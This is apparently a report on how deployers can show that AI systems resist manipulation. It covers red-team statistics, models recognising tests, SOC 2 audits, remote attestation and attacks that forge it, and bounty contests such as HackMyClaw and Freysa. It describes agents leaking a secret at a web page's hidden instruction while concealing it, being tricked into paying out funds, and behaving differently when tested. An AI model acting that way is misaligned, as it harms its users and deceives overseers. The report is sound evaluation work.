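Suppose that 50 of 10,000 attempts succeed, and that the judge recognises 80% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. It will report about 40 real successes and 100 false ones, or 1.4% instead of 0.5%. If people then check everything the judge flagged, they will remove the 100 false successes and report 0.4%, which is slightly too low. Checking apparent successes can only lower the rate. To find the ten that the judge missed, people would also have to read a random sample of the apparent failures. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

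Two reasonable methods of judging whether an attack succeeded can give considerably different results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections against agents, scored the same runs with a language model and with fixed rules. The average attack success rate was 19.6% when judged by the language model and 15.4% when judged by the rules. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figures were 16.8% and 7.5%. Fixed rules can miss a success that takes an unexpected form, while a language model may count a response as following an instruction when it only discusses it. A publisher that reports only one of these figures should at least say which kind of judge it used.

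In most scenarios of Gray Swan's contest, software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment from 0 to 10. Every score had to exceed 7 for an attack to count as successful. The organisers chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this one. A different threshold would have changed all the rates.

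The attacking program can also distort the result by refusing to write attacks. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of such requests in preliminary experiments. Suppose a red team plans 1,000 attacks, its program refuses to write 850, and 30 of the remaining 150 succeed. The success rate is 20% of the attacks that reached the target but only 3% of those planned. Owiredu-Ashley trained a separate attacker to avoid such refusals, but it still refused three times. All three refusals came in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models tested.

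In that pilot, the attacker jailbroke its targets in four of 15 conversations, or 26.7%. Fifteen conversations are too few to justify the decimal, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 8% and 55%. The three models under attack also served as judges, so each one graded some of its own answers.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. In automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, it found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

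In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changed the model's choices. Readers know that awareness mattered in many audits, but not whether it made the model look safer, or by how much. The true share of such audits may also be higher than reported, a limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

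Those audits looked for misbehaviour in general, so the 43% does not apply directly to tests of manipulation. A model that suspects a test might examine a document more warily than it would in ordinary use, which would make the deployed system look stronger than it is. It might also follow a planted instruction because it infers that nothing real is at stake, which would make the system look weaker.

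A deployer has an advantage over the developer because it can test with real material. A court could take filings from closed cases, insert prompt injections into some of them, and run them all through a copy of its tool in the usual way. The model would have few clues that it was being tested, because nearly everything it read would be genuine.

### Results that stay unpublished

A publisher can mislead without hiding any numbers, by choosing what to emphasise. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that the model and its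 safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic gave such declines little prominence under a reassuring headline.

Both statements can be true because they may rest on different tests. Anthropic's summary also said that Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use tests, so a careful reader could have noticed that it was not an improvement in every area. Simula found similar problems at the other companies and judged that Anthropic disclosed more on some points. It also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's best results, which depended on internal tools or on settings the public cannot use.

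Entire tests can also go unpublished without readers knowing. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported what CAISI and AISI had found at their companies, and chose what to include. SecureBio published its own findings, so OpenAI was not the only source for them. A deployer could go further by announcing a test before it starts and promising to publish the result whatever it is, so that people would know to ask why if nothing appeared.

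### From the model to the deployer's system

Red-team results depend on the task, so a developer's results for Claude or GPT may not be good evidence for a service that a public body builds on either model. In Gray Swan's contest, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.9% of the time when it used ordinary software tools and 16.2% when it operated a graphical interface.

Red-team results depend on the attacker's goal. The fixed attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money. An attacker who wants a court's AI tool to leave one argument out of a summary needs none of these, so a model could resist every attack in the benchmark and still write the biased summary. The deployer's own software adds other vulnerabilities. AISI found configuration flaws in OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or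 out without triggering moderation. A test of the model alone would not have found them, because they were in the product around it.

Few publications test the complete system. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 49 sources on the use of language models to detect fraud and moderate content. Most of the 18 sources on fraud and investigation included no adversarial testing, although fraudsters have an obvious motive to manipulate these systems. Gabani notes that organisations find it difficult to publish this work without helping adversaries, so some may have kept their test results private.

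The US Defense Department has published a little more than most public bodies. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a crowdsourced exercise run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and advising on medical questions. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

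Public bodies rarely volunteer a large number of failures, which makes the announcement more credible. But it did not identify the models or give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a failure rate or tell which models did best. It also counted vulnerabilities and biases together, and clinicians are better equipped to spot dangerous advice than to devise prompt injections. The exercise is useful evidence that the models needed more work before anyone used them on patients, but weak evidence of how well they resist manipulation.

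British readers have even less to go on for GOV.UK Chat, since GDS has published only a one-line verdict from its two outside security tests. A department could cover all eight facts in a short paragraph. For an imaginary chatbot, it might read as follows:

> From 4 to 15 May, five testers from an outside firm attacked a copy of version 3.2 with its usual guardrails on. We paid them a fixed fee. They could read the system prompt and plant text in guidance pages, and they revised their attacks after each reply. They made 6,400 attempts at 20 goals we had set in advance. Eleven attempts succeeded, achieving three of the goals. Two people checked every apparent success and a random sample of 500 apparent failures. We have repaired two of the three weaknesses and are still working on the other. We have withheld the wording of the attacks, but AISI has the full record. We commissioned no other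 outside test this year.

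## Can anyone attest that the tested system is the one in use?

The imaginary chatbot's red team attacked version 3.2 in May. By November the public might be using version 4.1, and readers would need a reason to think the May result still applied. A deployer can offer two kinds of attestation. In an audit attestation, a responsible person or independent auditor signs a statement that the controls described exist and work. Remote attestation is a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software a distant machine is running.

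### What changes after a test

A red-team result covers one combination of model, prompt, guardrails, tools and documents. If a deployer changes each of these five once a month, on different days, each combination lasts about six days, which is half the time the hypothetical red team spent attacking one.

Developers make some of the changes to a deployed system. A deployer that uses a model over the internet can often choose a dated version, but the developer eventually withdraws it. The developer may also change its own guardrails, or send some requests to another model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1.

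A system's settings can also affect its test results. Many operators compress a model to save memory by storing its numbers less precisely. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 58.9% of 500 general-knowledge questions correctly at 16 bits per number. Compressed to four bits, and with a different limit on the length of text, it scored between 48.6% and 52.6% in three runs. The share of toxic answers in another test hardly changed. A deployer therefore has to repeat the test it cares about after a change, because a steady score on one test doesn't show that the others held.

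### What does an auditor sign?

American accountants issue SOC 2 reports on companies that run services for other organisations. The company's management describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate and that its controls are good enough to meet its commitments. The accountant then gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether management is right.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so it is more useful for a system that keeps changing. Suppose a deployer has a rule that nobody may release a new prompt, model or guardrail until it has withstood a set of attacks. The auditor would check for a Type 1 report that the rule existed and made sense, and for a Type 2 report would also pick some of the releases from the period and look for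 test results dated before each one.

This evidence has the same statistical limits as a run of failed attacks. If the deployer made 200 changes and the auditor found no problem in a random 25, about 20 of the 200 could still have been released untested. The auditor would also check only whether the deployer followed its rule, so a deployer whose "set of attacks" was ten old jailbreaks could receive the same clean opinion as one that hired a skilled red team for every release.

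The public rarely sees the details of a SOC 2 audit, because auditors restrict the reports to customers and others with enough knowledge to interpret them. A company can publish a shorter version, called SOC 3, but it leaves out the auditor's tests and their results.

### What do the standards require about manipulation?

| Check | What the assessor examines | What it requires about manipulation |
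|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls for security and, if the client chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy | No set test; the auditor mainly examines the controls that the client has listed |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments, testing and monitoring | The organisation must assess risks and test its systems, but it sets its own pass mark |
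| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Firewalls, secure settings, updates, user access and protection from malware | Nothing specific |
| IT Health Check (UK) | Weaknesses that testers find in a government system | Depends on the agreed scope, which included jailbreaks for GOV.UK Chat |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, is the only one of these written for AI. An organisation can hold a certificate even if most attacks on its chatbot succeed, as long as it has identified the risk and followed its own procedures for handling it. The certificate covers only a stated scope, which may not include the chatbot.

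SOC 2 may soon change. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which owns it, last revised its guidance on the criteria in 2022, before most organisations used language models. The institute is consulting on new criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), and the consultation runs until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November the AICPA also proposed new rules on how a company must describe its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Requiring the description to identify the model, prompt and guardrails by version would help readers work out which system the auditor had examined.

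The institute has also partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer a certificate for AI systems and agents. Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of such systems. An insurer that covers the systems it certifies loses money when it passes a weak one, so it has a reason to be strict. A deployer could strengthen this evidence by disclosing whether its insurance covers losses from manipulation, and up to what amount.

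### Who pays the auditor, and who is liable?

The organisation under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of fabricating evidence and drafting conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this and attributes the similarity between its clients' reports to standard templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*.

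Shnider (2026), in *Fraudulent GRC Allegations*, pointed out that conclusions written in advance would breach the AICPA's independence rules. Shnider works for Coalfire, which also sells assessments and so has an interest in the dispute. If the allegations are true, the reports are worthless as evidence, because a company with no working controls could get one.

Large, established auditors can also miss serious problems or play them down. *This Industry Is a Joke* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined KPMG's audits of three American banks that collapsed in 2023. KPMG finished its audit of Silicon Valley Bank 14 days before the bank collapsed. The staff concluded that KPMG had known for years about problems at the banks and had faced no meaningful consequences. Auditors of AI systems have less experience and fewer settled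 rules than bank auditors.

Someone other than the auditor may be liable for a false statement. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk themselves. Listed companies also answer to shareholders. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* cites a class action against Upstart, an American lending platform, as a sign that shareholders are scrutinising what companies say about their AI.

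A government department has no shareholders to sue it, though a minister who misleads Parliament may face political consequences. People harmed by a manipulated public service would also struggle to sue its auditor. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to outside investors who relied on its accounts. Someone misled by a chatbot would probably have an even weaker connection to the auditor.

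### How remote attestation works

An auditor examines a system from time to time, but remote attestation can check it whenever a user connects. It takes five steps.

1. The deployer packages its software and computes a hash of it, a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the system prompt inside the package would produce a completely different hash.
2. The deployer enters the hash in a public log that lets it add entries but exposes any attempt to alter or delete them. Reviewers who have examined the package can confirm that the hash belongs to it.
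3. A server loads the package into a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from whoever runs it. The hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded, which engineers call a measurement.
4. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key. The manufacturer's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log. If it finds a match, it encrypts the user's question so that only the attested software can read it.

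Apple has used this method since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone. At the launch, Willison quoted Apple's promise that its devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software. Apple publishes that software so researchers can inspect it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any way for the company's engineers to load extra software later, even during an emergency. Otherwise, a server could pass the check and then run different software.

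Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service to Google's data centres. For components that could leak users' data, the proof must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so forging one vendor's signature would not be enough to fake the proof. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service.

Apple built this system to protect privacy. A researcher can confirm which software reads a user's email, but the proof does not show whether hidden text in the email can manipulate the model. If the approved software has a weakness, every correctly attested server has it too.

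### Tying a test result to the running system

Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to attach a test score to a model. The model, the test program and the test questions go into a trusted execution environment, which runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and a hash of each of the three inputs. A public log stores the statement. When someone later asks the model a question, the service can sign another statement that links the question and answer to that model and its score.

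The auditor can keep the questions secret from the developer, who can keep the model secret in turn. In red-teaming, this would let a deployer prove how its model scored against a set of attacks without publishing the attacks.

The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from using a general-purpose processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as usual.

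The prototype's tests also included very few attempts at manipulation. About 1.8% of the prompts in its toxicity test were jailbreaks, or roughly nine in 500. A deployer would need to replace them with a serious attack, preferably by a program that adapts its attempts. The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed proof that the compressed model was made from the full one. Compression changed the general-knowledge scores substantially, so it may also change how well the model resists attacks.

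A deployer might instead want to prove that it has not switched off its guardrail to save time or money. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent inside a program that passes everything through a published guardrail. The hardware signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the question and answer, while the agent's instructions stay private. The researchers simulated cheating by altering the guardrail's code, the signed proof or the answer, and the check caught all 210 attempts. The agent took about 34% longer to respond.

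When Jin and colleagues tested the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, it recognised only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid proof could accompany an answer that the guardrail had wrongly approved. They warn deployers not to present their method as proof of safety.

The agent's model (GPT-5.1) and Llama Guard ran on other companies' servers. The proof covered the program that called them, but users had to trust those companies to run the right models. GOV.UK Chat has the same problem because it relies on Claude. GDS could attest to its own code and prompts, but whoever runs Claude would have to attest to the model. A measurement of the software also would not cover the GOV.UK pages that the chatbot reads afterwards.

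### A record of what leaves the system

An attested system can still follow an injected instruction, so users may want a reliable record of what it sent to others. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) presents CORDE, a system that keeps such a record. It is for confidential AI services, which hide users' data even from the service provider.

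In their demonstration, a user gave an AI agent a secret reference number and told it not to send the number to anyone. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained instructions to open another web address with the secret number in it and not to mention doing so. The agent obeyed and told the user only that the café was open from 7 am to 7 pm.

CORDE made the leak visible but did not prevent it. Before any data derived from a user's input leaves the service, the software must record the exact content, the recipient and a reason in a ledger that runs in a separate trusted execution environment. The software sends the data only after the ledger confirms it has stored the entry, so if the ledger fails, nothing is sent. In the demonstration, the user could open the ledger and find the secret in a request to an unfamiliar address.

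The provider might try to hide an embarrassing entry, so the ledger numbers each user's entries consecutively and signs the latest number, which lets the user detect a gap. The provider could also write entries to one ledger and show the user another. Remote attestation lets the user check that the service writes to the ledger the user reads.

Shiina and colleagues tested CORDE on 723 tasks in a simulated world of shopping, music and other apps. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside servers matched entries in the ledger one to one. The average task took 154.34 seconds, 0.44% longer than without declarations. The percentage was small partly because the model was slow. Declarations took 0.8 seconds per task, which would be about 5% of a 15-second task.

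Users have to read the ledger, which could be tedious. The agent made about 18.5 outside requests per task, so someone who delegated ten tasks a week would have about 185 entries to check each week. The only reason given for the leak, that the model had selected an external tool, would not alert anyone. Software could search the entries for a user's known secrets, but it might miss one that the agent had reworded.

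The ledger also omits private answers to the user, because CORDE does not count them as disclosures. If a court used CORDE and a hidden sentence made its tool leave an argument out of a judge's summary, the ledger might not record the attack or the omission. CORDE could therefore support a deployer's claim that no attack has secretly leaked a user's data, but not that no attack has distorted an answer. Even the first claim depends on someone having reviewed the software and on secure hardware.

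### Attacks on trusted hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken that hardware since 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device for under $1,000 that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which let them sign a report for any software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without any protection. The attacker needs both physical access and control of the operating system, but Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, wrote that the attack takes three minutes.

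In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a newer device, which costs $159 in parts, to discard selected writes to a server's memory, so the processor read old data as if it were new. On Intel machines, they could start a server with a backdoor and replace its measurement with that of trusted software. The attacker needs to visit the machine only once.

Other attacks use only software and don't require physical access to the server. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys. An attacker with that secret can forge a report that the machine has the latest security updates. *Mior* (2026) describes another attack, which diverts memory traffic while an AMD server starts up and also lets an attacker forge valid reports. The attack targets SEV-SNP, the AMD technology on which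 Shiina and colleagues ran CORDE.

An attacker may be able to get around attestation without forging anything. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who found that an attacker could divert a user's connection after the check, so that the user's device verifies a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of binding the proof to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which WhatsApp uses.

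How much these attacks matter depends on whom the public distrusts. Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against physical attacks, and expect customers to trust whoever houses the machines. A ministry that ran its own servers could tamper with them to make an untested system look like the tested one. If it rented them from a cloud company, it would normally need that company's help to do this, so its attestation would be more convincing.

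Most mismatches between the tested system and the one in use are probably honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version or forgetting to turn a guardrail back on. Remote attestation can catch these even on hardware that a determined cheat could break, because a deployer that doesn't know about its mistake has no reason to forge a report.

Apple and Meta use remote attestation for AI services, and Microsoft has offered it for AI models in its cloud. Shiina and colleagues mention similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether any public body uses it for an AI service.

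A public body could give some evidence that the tested system is the one in use without special hardware. With every release, GDS could publish a hash of the private package that holds GOV.UK Chat's prompts, and AISI could publish the hash of the package it tested. The hashes would not reveal the prompts, but anyone could see whether they matched. The public would still have to trust GDS about which package was running, but if GDS published a false hash, it would be making a specific false claim that an auditor or a whistleblower could expose.

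## What does an unclaimed bounty prove?

If GDS published a hash of GOV.UK Chat's prompts with every release, outsiders could see when the prompts had changed, but not whether the change had made the chatbot easier to manipulate. An adversarial bounty, a reward for anyone who demonstrates a successful manipulation, can stay open through every release so that people can test each new version. If the reward is large and nobody claims it, the system is probably hard to manipulate. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried and what else they could have done with a working attack.

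### The price of a break

The economic argument comes from ordinary software. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness. The encryption company RSA had already offered up to $200,000 for breaking the kind of keys it used. Schechter thought the offer had put a reassuring lower limit on the cost of breaking them.

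A company can determine a lower limit on the cost of finding a new weakness in its software by offering a fixed reward for each one, repairing those reported, and continuing until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another weakness for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so if nobody does, the cost is probably higher than the reward. If someone claims the reward, it sets an upper limit instead, because a criminal could have bought the same attack at the same price.

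AI systems fit this argument less well because they are harder to repair. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, but a deployer that blocks one manipulation may leave many rewordings of it working. The deployer might have to pay for many of these before the reports stopped, or end the offer early.

Attackers can also reuse what they find. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, unless the attacker can spread that cost over ten or more thefts. A lawyer who found a hidden sentence that reliably misled a court's AI tool could put it in every petition.

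### When is an attempt worth making?

Let *q* be a person's chance of succeeding and being the first to claim, *R* the reward, *c* the cost of the time and computing, and *L* the expected cost of any legal trouble. For someone interested only in the money, trying is worthwhile if

*qR* > *c* + *L*.

Suppose a specialist would need 40 hours to try to break a system, values an hour at $100 and has an even chance of success. With no legal risk, the specialist should ignore any reward below $8,000. A $1,000 reward would therefore go unclaimed whether breaking the system cost $8,000 or $8 million.

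An unclaimed reward is therefore good evidence only if skilled people knew about it, were free to try, could learn from their failures and had no better use for a working attack. Yahoo's early rewards failed badly on the last condition. Wheeler (2013) reports that the company paid $12.50 per weakness, as a discount code for its own shop. The head of a security firm called such sums "a bad joke" because the black market paid far more, but added that researchers also work for recognition. eWeek's *NSS Labs Backs Global Bounty Program to Cut Software Flaw Prevalence* reports that, around the same time, Stefan Frei of the testing company NSS Labs said government agencies as well as criminals were offering extremely high prices.

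In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) identified another problem with Schechter's proposal. Searchers have to do the work whether or not they find anything, which discourages them from starting. The company offering the reward also can't see how many people are looking, so it can't tell whether a reward is unclaimed because many people failed or because nobody tried.

Ozment advised companies to keep the exact number of searchers secret, so that the searchers could not easily agree to hold back their findings while the reward rose. But the public needs that number to interpret the result. A deployer can avoid this conflict by keeping the reward constant, since searchers then gain nothing by waiting.

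### Six thousand emails

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant called Fiu an email address and challenged readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu used Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Its protection was about fifteen lines in its prompt telling it never to disclose the file or run commands from emails.

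Within three days, Fiu received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). People posed as auditors, support staff and Fiu's future self, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. By June, about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts in the contest, HackMyClaw, and nobody had extracted the secret (Willison, 2026, *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*).

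If all 6,000 emails were independent and equally good tests, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.05%. They were not equally good, because after a few hundred attacks Fiu began to skip emails that looked like prompt injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, Fiu wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise".

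Attacks are easier to spot when they make up almost all of an assistant's inbox than when a single one arrives among a week's genuine mail. As with the models that recognised Anthropic's audits, Fiu's behaviour in the test may not predict its behaviour in ordinary use. If only the first 500 emails reached an unsuspecting assistant, the bound is 0.6%.

Participants also got little feedback. The rules in hackmyclaw's *Get Your Claws On The Secrets* (2026) warned that Fiu would not answer failed attempts, although it did send some short replies. The rules also limited attacks to email and banned automated mass sending, which excluded programs like Shade. Most people sent a single message or a burst of variations. Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with Fiu would be more dangerous.

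A determined attacker could have practised on a copy of the assistant, because Irarrázaval published the prompt and configuration. But the copy would have cost money to run, and the prize was small. It was $500 or less until 26 February, when a sponsor added $500 to bring it to $1,000, and at least 4,000 of the 6,000 emails were sent before then. A specialist who charges $100 an hour would have had little reason to spend a day on it. The claim in Parauapebas was worth about 160 times the final prize.

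Shade, a much stronger attacker, often succeeded against Opus 4.6 when the model operated a graphical interface. The tasks differed, so the results don't conflict, but a deployer that cited HackMyClaw as proof that Opus 4.6 resists prompt injection would be leaving out Shade's successes.

The contest is still good evidence that a leading model with a short prompt can withstand casual attackers. Irarrázaval attributed the result mainly to the model and wanted to repeat the test with weaker ones. A Brazilian experiment suggests that many weaker models would fail. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a secret code and told them to protect it. An AI agent guided by a researcher then tried to extract the code, reading each reply before writing its next message.

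The attack succeeded against 296 of the models. The researchers discarded 17 others and had not finished with the remaining 50, so they did not report that any model had withstood the attack. The test was easier for the attacker than HackMyClaw because the secret was in the system prompt, the attacker typed to the model directly, and many of the models were cheap or specialised. Serpa and colleagues also counted a single leak as a success, so their 82% is the share of models that leaked at least once, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

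### The 482nd message

In a November 2024 contest, an AI agent called Freysa controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. Anyone could pay to send Freysa a message and try to get it to release the money. The first message cost $10, each later one cost 0.78% more than the one before, and 70% of the fees went into the pot.

Shortly before the Freysa challenge ended, ForkLog reported that 183 people had sent 461 messages without success. Then a player persuaded Freysa that its function for approving transfers also handled incoming money, and offered to donate $100. Freysa called the function and paid out the whole pot. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports a total of 482 attempts by 195 players and a prize of $47,316.05.

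The number of attempts fits ForkLog's earlier figure. The fees don't seem to explain the whole prize, because 482 messages at the published prices would have added only about $37,000 to the pot. The rest may have come from the organisers or from a rise in the cryptocurrency's price.

The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. At that price, a player needed at least a 0.95% chance of winning for the message to be worth sending. After 481 failures, the rule of three would have put the chance below 0.62%, so a player who trusted that bound would not have sent it. But the winner had a new idea, and the earlier failures were little evidence of whether it would work. GDS's record of 508 failed jailbreaks is almost the same length.

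Freysa is an old system, and the trick might well fail on current models. But the statistical problem does not depend on the model. A growing prize can attract better attackers, so the attempts made for a small prize may not resemble the one that eventually succeeds.

### Persistence and feedback

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, drew far more persistent attackers. Participants had to send an email that would make another person's AI email assistant take an action its user had not requested. Each level combined a scenario, one of two models and one of five defences, one of which combined the other four. Microsoft told participants which defences they faced, so they could design attacks against each.

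| Contest | People | Attempts | Attempts per person | Prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freysa | 195 | 482 | 2.5 | $47,316 | One success, which ended the contest |
| LLMail-Inject | 621 | 370,724 | 597 | $10,000, shared | The two best teams each solved 36 levels |
| HackMyClaw | About 2,000 | About 6,000 | 3 | $1,000 | No success |

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest offered less than three cents per attempt, compared with about 17 cents in HackMyClaw, yet its participants tried about 200 times as often. Money can't explain the difference. LLMail-Inject had a leaderboard, bonus points for solving a level early, and many levels of varying difficulty, so a participant who failed at one could make progress on another.

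The winner of Microsoft's contest would have liked to read the assistant's replies, as a real attacker could by testing on their own account. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* points out that the results show attackers do not always need to see the replies. That weakens one criticism of HackMyClaw, that its attackers could not see them, although the two models in Microsoft's contest, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, were much easier to manipulate than Opus 4.6.

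Microsoft reused two of the scenarios in a second contest in March 2025, with $6,000 in prizes. It had improved the defences, partly with a blocklist built from attacks that succeeded in the first round. A deployer that repeats a contest this way can find out whether its repairs stop new attacks as well as old ones.

### What do AI developers pay for?

Developers' bounty programmes often exclude the manipulation deployers would most like to know about. When OpenAI opened its first programme in 2023, it paid for ordinary security flaws but not jailbreaks. In March 2026 it added a programme for safety problems, which covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent or leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time.

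That threshold keeps OpenAI from paying for flukes, but it also excludes dangerous attacks. An injection that works 30% of the time would earn nothing, yet an attacker who made ten independent attempts with it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Google started a separate reward programme for its AI products in October 2025, with a basic maximum of $20,000. It pays most for attacks that make an AI product change a victim's account or data. It does not pay for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, and Google asks people to report those through the product itself. An unclaimed reward is therefore no evidence that Google's chatbot cannot be made to say something offensive.

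Anthropic's best-known bounties have been for universal jailbreaks. It first tested a new set of guardrails on a private group, offering up to $15,000. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to break them, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public for a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

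A deployer that had stopped after the private test could have advertised an unclaimed $15,000 reward. The second result does not prove that the first group was unskilled, because Anthropic had made the system more permissive between the two tests. The first version had refused too many harmless questions to be practical. A bounty can easily go unclaimed when a system refuses almost everything, so a deployer should also publish how often its system refuses ordinary users.

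Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent and the successes. OpenAI's 2025 bounties on biological misuse offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and required participants to sign confidentiality agreements covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Keeping the prompts secret is reasonable when they might help someone make a weapon. But if the agreement also covers how many people tried and failed, the public has to rely on OpenAI for the result.

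### Are there public bounties on public systems?

Governments have for years paid people to report flaws in their computer systems, but have seldom paid them to show that their AI can be manipulated. In early 2024 the US Defense Department ran a contest with $24,000 in prizes for examples of bias in a language model. AISI and CAISI helped to run Gray Swan's contest, but contestants attacked the developers' models rather than a service that either government provides.

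GDS has said that it can't offer paid bounties because of its funding structure, although it accepts reports of security flaws. Readers therefore can't infer anything from the absence of a claimed bounty on GOV.UK Chat. No Brazilian court seems to offer a reward for manipulating its AI tools either.

Switzerland's test of its electronic voting system is the best precedent for a public bounty on a system that citizens must trust. For four weeks in February and March 2019, Swiss Post invited anyone to attack the system and offered up to 50,000 francs for changing votes without detection. About 3,200 people registered. They submitted 173 reports. Swiss Post accepted 16, all in the least serious category.

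People working outside the contest found the serious flaw after reading the source code. Swiss Post had made the code available to those who accepted its conditions, and copies soon circulated more widely. On 12 March, with the contest still running, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague announced that they had found a way to forge one of the system's central proofs.

The system shuffled the encrypted votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter, then produced a mathematical proof that the shuffle had not changed any votes. The proof relied on nobody knowing how certain numbers were related. The code did not ensure this, so whoever generated the numbers could learn the relationship, alter votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

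Swiss Post pointed out that exploiting the flaw would have required control over part of its own equipment. Outside contestants therefore had little chance of demonstrating the flaw, however large the prize. But the need for inside access was a poor excuse, because the proof was meant to protect voters even if an insider tampered with the votes. Swiss Post suspended the system at the end of March after researchers found further flaws.

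If Lewis and colleagues had kept to the contest, Swiss Post could have truthfully reported that thousands of people had tried to manipulate the vote and all had failed, even though the system had a flaw that made its main safeguard worthless.

### Who is allowed to try?

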